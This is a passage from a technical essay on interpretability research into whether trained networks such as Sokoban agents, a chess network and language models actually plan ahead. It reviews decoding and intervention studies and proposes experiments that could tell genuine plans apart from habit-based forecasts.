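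Sokoban may suit this kind of planning unusually well, because the network has a set of numbers for every square and a move affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues found similar maps in a 24-layer network without recurrence, where the boxes' routes became easier to decode up to about the tenth layer. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment that isn't a grid.

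### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had earlier claimed, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, that a network had learned to look ahead. They studied the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the search program that the engine combines it with. They used puzzles that the network solved and that are hard to solve without considering later moves.

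A typical line in these puzzles consists of the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. The researchers changed the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the network's resulting activity into its processing of the original position, one square at a time. Copying the activity for the destination square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Blocking the flow of information from that square to the first move's destination also made the network less likely to choose the correct first move. Decoders could also identify the player's second move.

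Leela's network is trained to match how often the search program visits each move, which distils search into its weights. But it could have learned many familiar patterns, such as a sacrifice followed by checkmate, and recognising one would let it represent the second move without comparing alternatives. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines of play. How it does this depends strongly on the position.

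A network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the network chose another. The later moves of the correct line were still decodable and influenced the probability of the correct first move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

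In these puzzles, the network is about to play a different move from the one that starts the decoded line, so the line doesn't forecast its actual behaviour. The line could still forecast what would follow the correct first move, like the SR rows that a rat stores for each turn at S. In either case, the line does not control what the network does, and someone who took it for the network's plan would predict the wrong move.

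### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Language models produce one token at a time, so researchers have looked for words that a model represents before writing them and that affect what it writes in the meantime. Hanna and Ameisen, whose definition of planning requires both, tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to choose "a" or "an" after prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is".

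The two smallest models always chose "a". The middle-sized ones chose "an" more often when it was correct, and the largest did so more than 80 percent of the time. In another task, the smaller models could work out how many dogs were left when four out of five had gone, but wrote "there are 1 dog", so their problem wasn't always a lack of knowledge.

To see how the models chose between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce the output of part of a model from that part's input. At the word "is", features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", were already active. In sentences where a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying them by five made it more likely. The same changes had little effect in sentences that needed "a", probably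 because "a" is more common and the models choose it by default.

The feature for "accountant" might have promoted "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. But when the noun features were changed and all other features were kept fixed, the effects became much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, including some that promote the article.

These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but a consistent forecast could meet them too. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to "accountant" and 0.3 to "bookkeeper". The probability of "an" should be 0.7, because the article has to fit the noun. If a researcher raises the probability of "accountant" to 0.9, the probability of "an" should also rise to 0.9. The model doesn't need to have chosen a noun for this to happen, and if it writes "a", it can continue with "bookkeeper".

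Showing that a change to a model's representation of the future changes its behaviour is weaker evidence of a plan in language models than in rats or Sokoban agents. A language model writes by drawing words from its own forecast of the text, so changing the forecast changes its behaviour even if it never selects one option over another. Evidence that the model settles on "accountant" before it writes "an", as the Sokoban network settles on one of two routes, would help show that it has a plan.

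### Rhymes, code and improvisation

A rhyming couplet gives a model more opportunity to plan, because it could choose the last word before it starts the second line. As Nainani and colleagues recount, Jack Lindsey and colleagues showed in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. It normally ended that line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit".

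This is better evidence for a plan than the choice of an article. The model represented two possible endings, and when the ending changed, so did the words before it. A forecast with two likely endings could behave the same way, but it would have to cover a whole line, not just a single article.

The Qwen-3 models rely much less on such preparation. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60 percent of the time. At the end of the first line, the models had features for the sound of the rhyme, such as "-ayed", but usually none for a particular word. When the researchers suppressed these features and strengthened those for a different sound, the larger models used the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, so the features control how the next line ends.

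If the models had also prepared for the new rhyme, the words they wrote before it should have suited it better than the words of the original line did. To check this, the researchers removed the last word from both versions and had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. The model seems to keep the sound available and choose a suitable word near the end of the line.

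There were a few exceptions, in which features promoted a specific word, such as "night", before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features as the models continued children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word. These features were active in only a small minority of couplets.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of the model's features passed their test for planning. Features for "habit" influenced the output only immediately before the word, when the model seems to have combined information about the rhyming sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it". A fitting rhyme therefore doesn't show that the model was already representing the word when it began the line.

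The same model did plan in some programming tasks, according to the paper's test. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which Python numbers as item 1. Just before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, features for the "1" that would follow were already active. Suppressing them made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed. This example has the same weakness as the choice of an article, because a model that expects the sorting instruction to follow should also expect a comma. In other tasks the model improvised, and sometimes it switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

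Nainani and colleagues also compared the model with its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The base version solved the tasks where the instruction-trained model improvised, but did worse on those where the instruction-trained model planned. They conclude that instruction training improves planning that already exists. All the open models in these experiments are small by current standards. Planning became more common with size among the Qwen-3 models, so its weakness in a model with 14 billion parameters is little evidence about the much larger models that people use now.

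### Decoding ten moves from a language-model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grid mazes that it could see in full. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers tried to decode its next ten moves from its activity, once just before this reasoning and once just after. The decoder output all ten moves at once, and they counted how often the first N were all correct.

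The decoder identified the first move in 41.5 percent of cases before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it. It was also more accurate after the reasoning for sequences of up to four moves. For longer sequences, it was more accurate before the reasoning, when it identified 7.3 percent of five-move sequences and 3.8 percent of seven-move sequences correctly. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the longer route and towards the next move.

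Random guessing would get five moves right in only 0.1 percent of cases, so 7.3 percent may look like good evidence of a longer plan. But agents often walk straight ahead. If a decoder identifies the first move 41.5 percent of the time and the agent then repeats its previous move with probability 0.65, simply repeating the first move would give

0.415 × 0.65⁴ = 0.074

or 7.4 percent for five moves. For seven moves it would give 3.1 percent. The probability of 0.65 is made up, and agents in narrow mazes may turn more often. But a decoder that knew only the first move could plausibly do about as well as the one in the experiment, so the comparison needs a baseline that includes the agent's habit of going straight.

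The decoder may also have done some of the navigation itself. Arghal and colleagues found that another decoder could recover a rough map of the maze from the same model, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. This map was about 75 percent accurate before the reasoning and 60 percent after it. A decoder with information about both positions could guess the general direction of the route, and would do this less well as the map became less accurate. They argue against this explanation because a larger decoder did no better. This is some evidence, but they had only 3,000 routes for training, and a larger decoder may need more.

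Only the next few moves became easier to decode after the agent reasoned. If it had worked out a whole route and kept it in the recorded activity, the later moves should have become easier to decode too. The agent reasons again before every move, so it may not need to store more than the next one. It could also have written a longer route into its reasoning text and reread it when necessary, instead of keeping it in the recorded activity.

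Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the agent's moves by copying in activity from runs where they had moved the agent or the goal. Copying at a single layer, at positions like those used for decoding, had no effect. The moves changed only when they copied activity at every layer at once, either at the part of the prompt that described the maze or just before the model wrote its answer. So the agent may not use the information that the decoder found.

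Learned associations unrelated to its goal also influence the agent's behaviour. One maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

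## Experiments that would separate predictive features from plans

A researcher can restart a trained network from the same state many times, override its moves and rewrite its activity. This allows tests that would be difficult or impossible with a rat. Six of these tests can help determine whether a decoded future is a plan. The two-step maze can illustrate them, with a trained network in place of the rat.

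### Comparing a decoder with the agent's habits

The most basic test is whether a decoder predicts the agent's future better than a forecast based on the agent's habits. To make that forecast, the researcher starts the agent many times from every state, records where it goes, and estimates its SR from these runs. If the decoder predicts the agent's position exactly 50 steps ahead, the matching baseline is P⁵⁰, the probability of being in each place after 50 steps, rather than the SR, which sums over all future steps. The restarts shouldn't copy the network's hidden activity, because any plan held there would then shape the baseline too.

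At S, the forecast always predicts A1 and is right 81 percent of the time, which is the baseline. A decoder that is right 83 percent of the time adds little, and it takes about 1,500 test runs to be reasonably sure that it adds anything. A decoder that is right 97 percent of the time shows that the activity at S differs from run to run in a way that matches where the agent goes. Information about the first turn alone would bring a decoder to only 90 percent, so the activity at S must also contain information about the second turn.

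Even 97 percent would not establish a plan. Perhaps a light at S comes on before some runs, and the agent has learned to go to B2 when it does. An SR that treats "S with the light on" and "S with the light off" as separate states would then do as well as the decoder. The baseline therefore needs to include any cue that could trigger a habit, but it can't include everything the agent has observed and done. Apart from any random numbers the network has used, its activity contains no information beyond that history, so a perfect forecast from the history would match or beat any decoder, whether or not the agent plans.

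Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends that researchers choose the baseline before they look at the decoder's scores. If no single baseline is clearly right, they should report a series in which each baseline includes more information than the last. In the maze, the series could start with the agent's location, then add visible cues such as the light, and then recent moves and rewards. If the decoder's advantage disappears when the light is added, the decoder was probably picking up a habit cue.

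Garg also places each score on a scale between a floor, which is the baseline, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from everything the network has received as input:

share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 81 percent and a ceiling of 100 percent, the decoder that scores 83 percent covers 11 percent of the headroom, and the one that scores 97 percent covers 84 percent. But the ceiling may be much lower, because many trained agents draw each action at random from the policy's probabilities. If this agent does so only when it reaches a junction, nothing at S can predict the result of the draw, so the ceiling is also 81 percent and there is no headroom to measure.

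Comparing a decoder with a simple baseline can change the interpretation of a published result. Earlier work had decoded the coordinates of places from the language model Llama-2. For places in New York City, those decoders explained 22 to 36 percent of the variation in coordinates, depending on the size of Llama-2. Garg found that a simple model given only short letter sequences from the place names explained 33 percent, so the earlier results for this city can't show that Llama-2 contains a map.

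Subtracting the baseline's score from the decoder's can miss information that the network's activity carries about the present run, because the activity may lack something else that the baseline has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Conditional probing* by training one decoder on the baseline information alone and another on the baseline information together with the activity, so any improvement must come from the activity.

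The decoding studies of ForageWorld and Sokoban did not include a successor representation (SR) baseline. As their baselines, Simmons-Edler and colleagues used the average displacement, and Bush and colleagues used what the agent could see on the board. An SR baseline would be easy to add to either study, since both environments are simulations that researchers can restart at will.

### Changing the goal

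If the researcher moves the food from A1 to B1 and the network's input shows the move, a plan should change before the agent takes a step, while a forecast based on a single fixed policy should not. Changing the goal is therefore a good test for habits, but stored predictions can also respond to new goals.

*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes agents that learned the successor representation (SR) of a maze once and then went to one goal after another, recomputing only their preferences. An agent with a second, coarser level of states reached all 16 goals in three mazes. An agent without that level reached 7, none of them in the largest maze. Distant goals are therefore a harder test than near ones, but an agent that reaches them could still be using an SR.

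A better choice is a goal that requires a combination of moves the agent has never needed before, such as the food at the end of left-right-left, which the rat with only two stored habits could not find. A large network might still reach such a goal by interpolating between goals it knows. The researcher can make interpolation harder by placing the new goal next to a familiar one but behind a wall, so that the two require different first moves.

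In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues ran a behavioural version of this test. They swapped the agent's start and goal and found no significant change in any measure of performance. This is evidence against a fixed habit, but a network that forecasts the best route to each goal would do equally well. Arghal and colleagues did not report whether the decoded routes reversed.

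Another of their mazes had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which contained a useless key, and the agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. If an object can attract the agent without being its goal, a decoded route may change when the goal moves only because a conspicuous object has moved. Moving an irrelevant object in some runs would control for this confound.

### Changing a connection when the weights are frozen

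Changing a connection in the maze is the classic test for an outdated map, but it works less well on trained networks than on rats. Rats keep learning during the experiment, whereas researchers usually freeze a network's weights after training. An SR stored in frozen weights stays the same however often the agent walks through the changed passage, so the network will fail the test. A network that plans by searching will also fail if its map of the maze is stored in the weights, as it is in the spacetime attractor.

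With frozen weights, the change can affect the network's choice only through its input or its hidden activity. A network trained on thousands of layouts may have learned to compute a new map for each layout, much as SR-MB recalculates M. It would then respond to a new wall immediately, without comparing routes, so a success may only mean that the network recomputed its forecast. If the network fails, that may only mean that the map was in the weights.

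Testing two different changes is more informative than testing one. Suppose A1 has food worth 10, B1 has food worth 6, and the network takes the left door in either middle room 90 percent of the time. The left doors normally lead to A1 and B1. In one test, the researcher swaps the passages from A with those from B, so that A leads to B1 and B2, and B leads to A1 and A2. In the other, the researcher swaps only the two passages from A, so that its left door leads to the empty room A2 and its right door leads to A1.

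| Network | First turn after the swap between rooms | First turn after the swap within A |
|---|---|---|
| Stored map | A | A |
| Recomputed map, old door habits | B | B |
| Search | B | A |

The second column distinguishes the recomputed map from a search. The network correctly represents where the doors lead, but its forecast is still based on taking the left door in A, so it values the turn into A at 0.081 × 10 = 0.81 and the turn into B at 4.37. A search values the turn into A at 8.1 because its calculation is based on taking the better door.

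These two tests work only if the network has a fixed habit at the doors. A network trained on many layouts may instead have learned a rule, such as taking whichever door leads to visible food. A forecast based on that rule would also favour A, so the researcher would need layouts where such simple rules fail.

Some networks can learn about a new environment from their input while their weights stay frozen. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer trained to do this on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The transformer stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier inputs and retrieved them when it had to decide, a strategy that fitted neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. If a passage in the environment changed after the network had stored these results, they would presumably be out of date, like the rows of an SR. Varying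 when a change appears in the network's input could therefore show how much the network computes in advance.

Bush and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment on a network whose activity researchers could decode. They added and removed walls in Sokoban, but the network could see each new layout at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network recomputed a forecast or ran a search.

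### Overriding a move

Suppose the maze also has a passage from B back to A. When the agent is about to turn into A, the researcher can override the move and send it into B. The agent normally enters B only on its way to B1 or B2, so the largest end-room entry in the SR's row for B is the one for B1. An agent that had planned to reach A1 still has a reason to go there. If the decoded destination changes to B1, it depends on the agent's current location. It reflects the earlier choice if it stays at A1 and the decoded route now runs back through A.

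An agent that always heads for the best food it can see would also go back to A1, without keeping a plan. To rule this out, the researcher can make A1 and B1 equally good, so that only the earlier choice favours A1. But B1 is now closer, so a sensible planner might switch to it. Going back to A1 is therefore good evidence that the earlier choice still governs the agent's actions, while switching to B1 is only weak evidence that the agent had no plan.

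Overriding the agent's moves also puts the network into situations that were rare in training, where a decoder trained on ordinary runs may be unreliable. To test the decoder there, the researcher should let the agent continue freely after the override and check whether it goes where the decoder predicted.

A researcher can test a language model by changing a word in its output. Suppose features for "accountant" are active and the model is about to write "an", but the researcher writes "a" instead. If the features only forecast a likely noun, the forecast should shift to nouns that fit after "a", such as "bookkeeper". If the model plans to write "accountant", it might insert an adjective that fits, as in "a certified accountant". That phrase is common even without a plan, so the researcher would have to compare how often it appears with and without the "accountant" features active beforehand.

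Neither the ForageWorld nor the Sokoban researchers tested whether a decoded destination stays the same after a forced wrong turn. Bush and colleagues forced their agent to stand still, but this left it in the same place with the same routes available.

### Writing in a destination

Editing a network's activity can show whether a represented destination controls the agent or only informs it. Networks trained by reinforcement learning often output both an action and an estimate of the current state's value, so researchers can measure how an edit affects each.

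Suppose the researcher raises the activity for B1 by the equivalent of 0.3 in the SR. If the activity is a prediction, the value estimate should change by 0.3 times the network's reward estimate for B1. It should go up by 3 if B1 has cheese worth 10 and down by 3 if B1 has a shock worth −10. If the activity is instead a planned destination, raising it should send the agent to B1 regardless of the reward estimate.

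The destination should require several moves that the edit does not specify, such as going round a wall or pushing a box aside. If the agent's moves change so that it gets there, the network has computed the steps from the destination. An edit that only changes the next action shows much less, because editing activity that contains no plan can do the same. Taufeeque and colleagues changed their Sokoban agent's next action in 99.7 percent of cases by editing channels that represent only that action, and in 86.3 percent by editing the channels for box routes.

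The researcher should also make the edit only once, to test whether the network keeps to the new route without further edits. When Bush and colleagues steered their agent along a longer route, they blocked the short route again at every step and kept adding the direction of the long route until the agent had taken its first step along it. Their results show that the edited activity influences behaviour, but they don't show that the agent would have kept to the new route after a single edit.

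A language model can write a target word without writing the words that would prepare for it. When Hanna and Ameisen steered models with the features for a planned noun, the models often wrote the noun but seldom wrote "a" or "an". Researchers therefore need to examine the words before the noun, because counting only how often the noun appeared would have made the edit look like a successful change of plan.

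### Finding the routes that lose

If an agent selects a route, its network's activity should also represent routes it doesn't select. To look for them, the researcher builds a maze with two possible routes and decodes the network's activity at every stage of a single run, before the agent moves. Both routes should appear at first, and then one should disappear. The researcher repeats the run with a different reward at the far end of one route, leaving everything near the agent unchanged. If the route that remained the first time now disappears instead, the network is selecting by outcome.

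A successor representation (SR) would keep both routes. But a decoder can also produce two faint routes when its prediction of the agent's route is uncertain, and one of them can fade as the prediction becomes more certain. Averaging over many runs makes this ambiguity worse, because both routes may appear in the average even if each run contains only one.

Intervening on the competition between routes avoids much of this ambiguity. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which two routes suppressed each other, both stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks they had trained independently. The two routes in the experiment were equally good, though, and a slightly stronger connection for "down" than for "right" seems to have broken the tie. The experiment therefore shows that the routes compete, but not that a better outcome helps a route win. Repeating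 it with a clearly worse route that starts out stronger would test this.

The comparison may also have happened before the information reached the network. A reviewer of the spacetime attractor paper by Jensen and colleagues suspected that the reward inputs already provided most of the planning computation, in which case the network might only be processing a planned sequence in its input. Researchers who find competing routes should therefore check what a simple decoder can recover from the input alone.

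### Why extra computation is ambiguous

A recurrent network can use extra thinking time either to plan or to extend a forecast. Many researchers treat a benefit from extra time as a sign of planning, but it could come from either. As Russek and colleagues noted, each round of computation can add one more term of the sum that defines the successor representation (SR).

In the two-step maze, the network starts with activity only for S. After one round, its activity is 0.81 for A and 0.09 for B, and an end room cannot yet be decoded. After two rounds, the end rooms have their usual entries, and the decoder outputs A1, which is correct 81 percent of the time. The decoded future now extends further ahead and is more accurate, but the network has not compared any routes.

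In a larger environment, the improvement can continue for many rounds. If the agent never stops moving and γ is 0.9, the sum reaches 47 percent of its final value after 5 rounds and 89 percent after 20. The agent's choices can also improve, because food ten steps away doesn't affect the value estimates until the tenth round, and an agent that acts before then will ignore it. This could produce results like those from Sokoban, where waiting improved both the decoded maps and the agent's success, and longer corridors required more waiting.

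A Sokoban network can also extend routes further without any change in how it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, and a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could then solve a 40-by-40 level.

A researcher could test whether a network uses the time to choose between routes by keeping all the distances the same and varying the rewards. Spreading a forecast takes the same number of rounds whether the two rewards are 10 and 2 or 10 and 9. If the network chooses by comparing the routes' outcomes, the decoded map should take longer to settle on one route when the rewards are close.

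Another sign of search would be an early preference that reverses after both outcomes are within the forecast's range. An earlier reversal could just mean that the distant food had started to affect the preference. Cutting the connections through which routes compete should also make the network choose worse without shortening the routes it represents. Together, these results would be much better evidence of search than a benefit from waiting.

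### Combining the tests

Passing several tests is convincing only if the tests rule out different explanations. A network that recomputes its forecast from the layout could pass both the goal test and the simplest connection test, so passing the second adds little. The edit test and the search for losing routes complement each other better. A network with a single stored route could pass the edit test, but it would have no losing routes to find. A network whose routes compete would pass the search, but it might ignore the winning route when it acts and so fail the edit test. If the same activity passes both tests, neither explanation fits.

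The decoding and editing results have to concern the same activity. If a decoder finds competing routes in one layer and editing another layer changes behaviour, the researcher still has to show that the route that wins in the first layer determines what the second layer represents. The SR baseline is worth running first because it can show that there is nothing beyond habit to explain, although it can't establish that the agent has a plan.

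A negative result can come from looking for the wrong quantity. Garg re-examined decoders for a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. A linear decoder scored 99 percent when each square was labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty", but only 74 percent when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". A baseline that used who had placed each disc and ignored the flips scored 80 percent, so the colour labels alone would have suggested that the network did not track flips in a form that a linear decoder could read. A network could similarly represent its destination as a direction from its present position, and a decoder for fixed coordinates would miss it. Researchers can reduce this risk by trying the same decoder on a network they have built to plan.

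The agent may also plan only some of the time. Suppose it plans on 30 percent of runs and follows its habits on the rest. If a decoder at S is right 97 percent of the time when the agent plans and 81 percent when it follows habits, the overall score is 86 percent. That looks like a small improvement on the baseline, even though the agent often plans. Researchers should therefore separately examine situations where habits work badly, since people seem to search more in them and networks may too.

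| Test | Predictive feature | Plan | Main confound | Done in trained networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR baseline | No better than the agent's habits | Better, when choices vary between runs | Habit cues missing from the baseline | No |
| New goal | Fixed forecast stays the same | Changes before the agent moves | Stored predictions combined with new rewards | Yes, mainly in behaviour |
| Changed connection | Outdated, or recomputed with old habits | Takes account of better choices later on | Frozen weights, or simple rules | Partly, in Sokoban |
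| Overridden move | What usually follows from the new place | A new route to the chosen destination | A general tendency to approach the goal | Only forced waiting, in Sokoban |
| Written-in destination | Value shifts with the expected reward | Unedited moves change to reach it | Repeated edits that steer each step | Yes, but not with a single edit and no reward |
| Losing routes | A lasting mixture based on habit | Several routes, one selected by outcome | An uncertain decoder, or a growing forecast | Yes, in Sokoban, with equally good routes |
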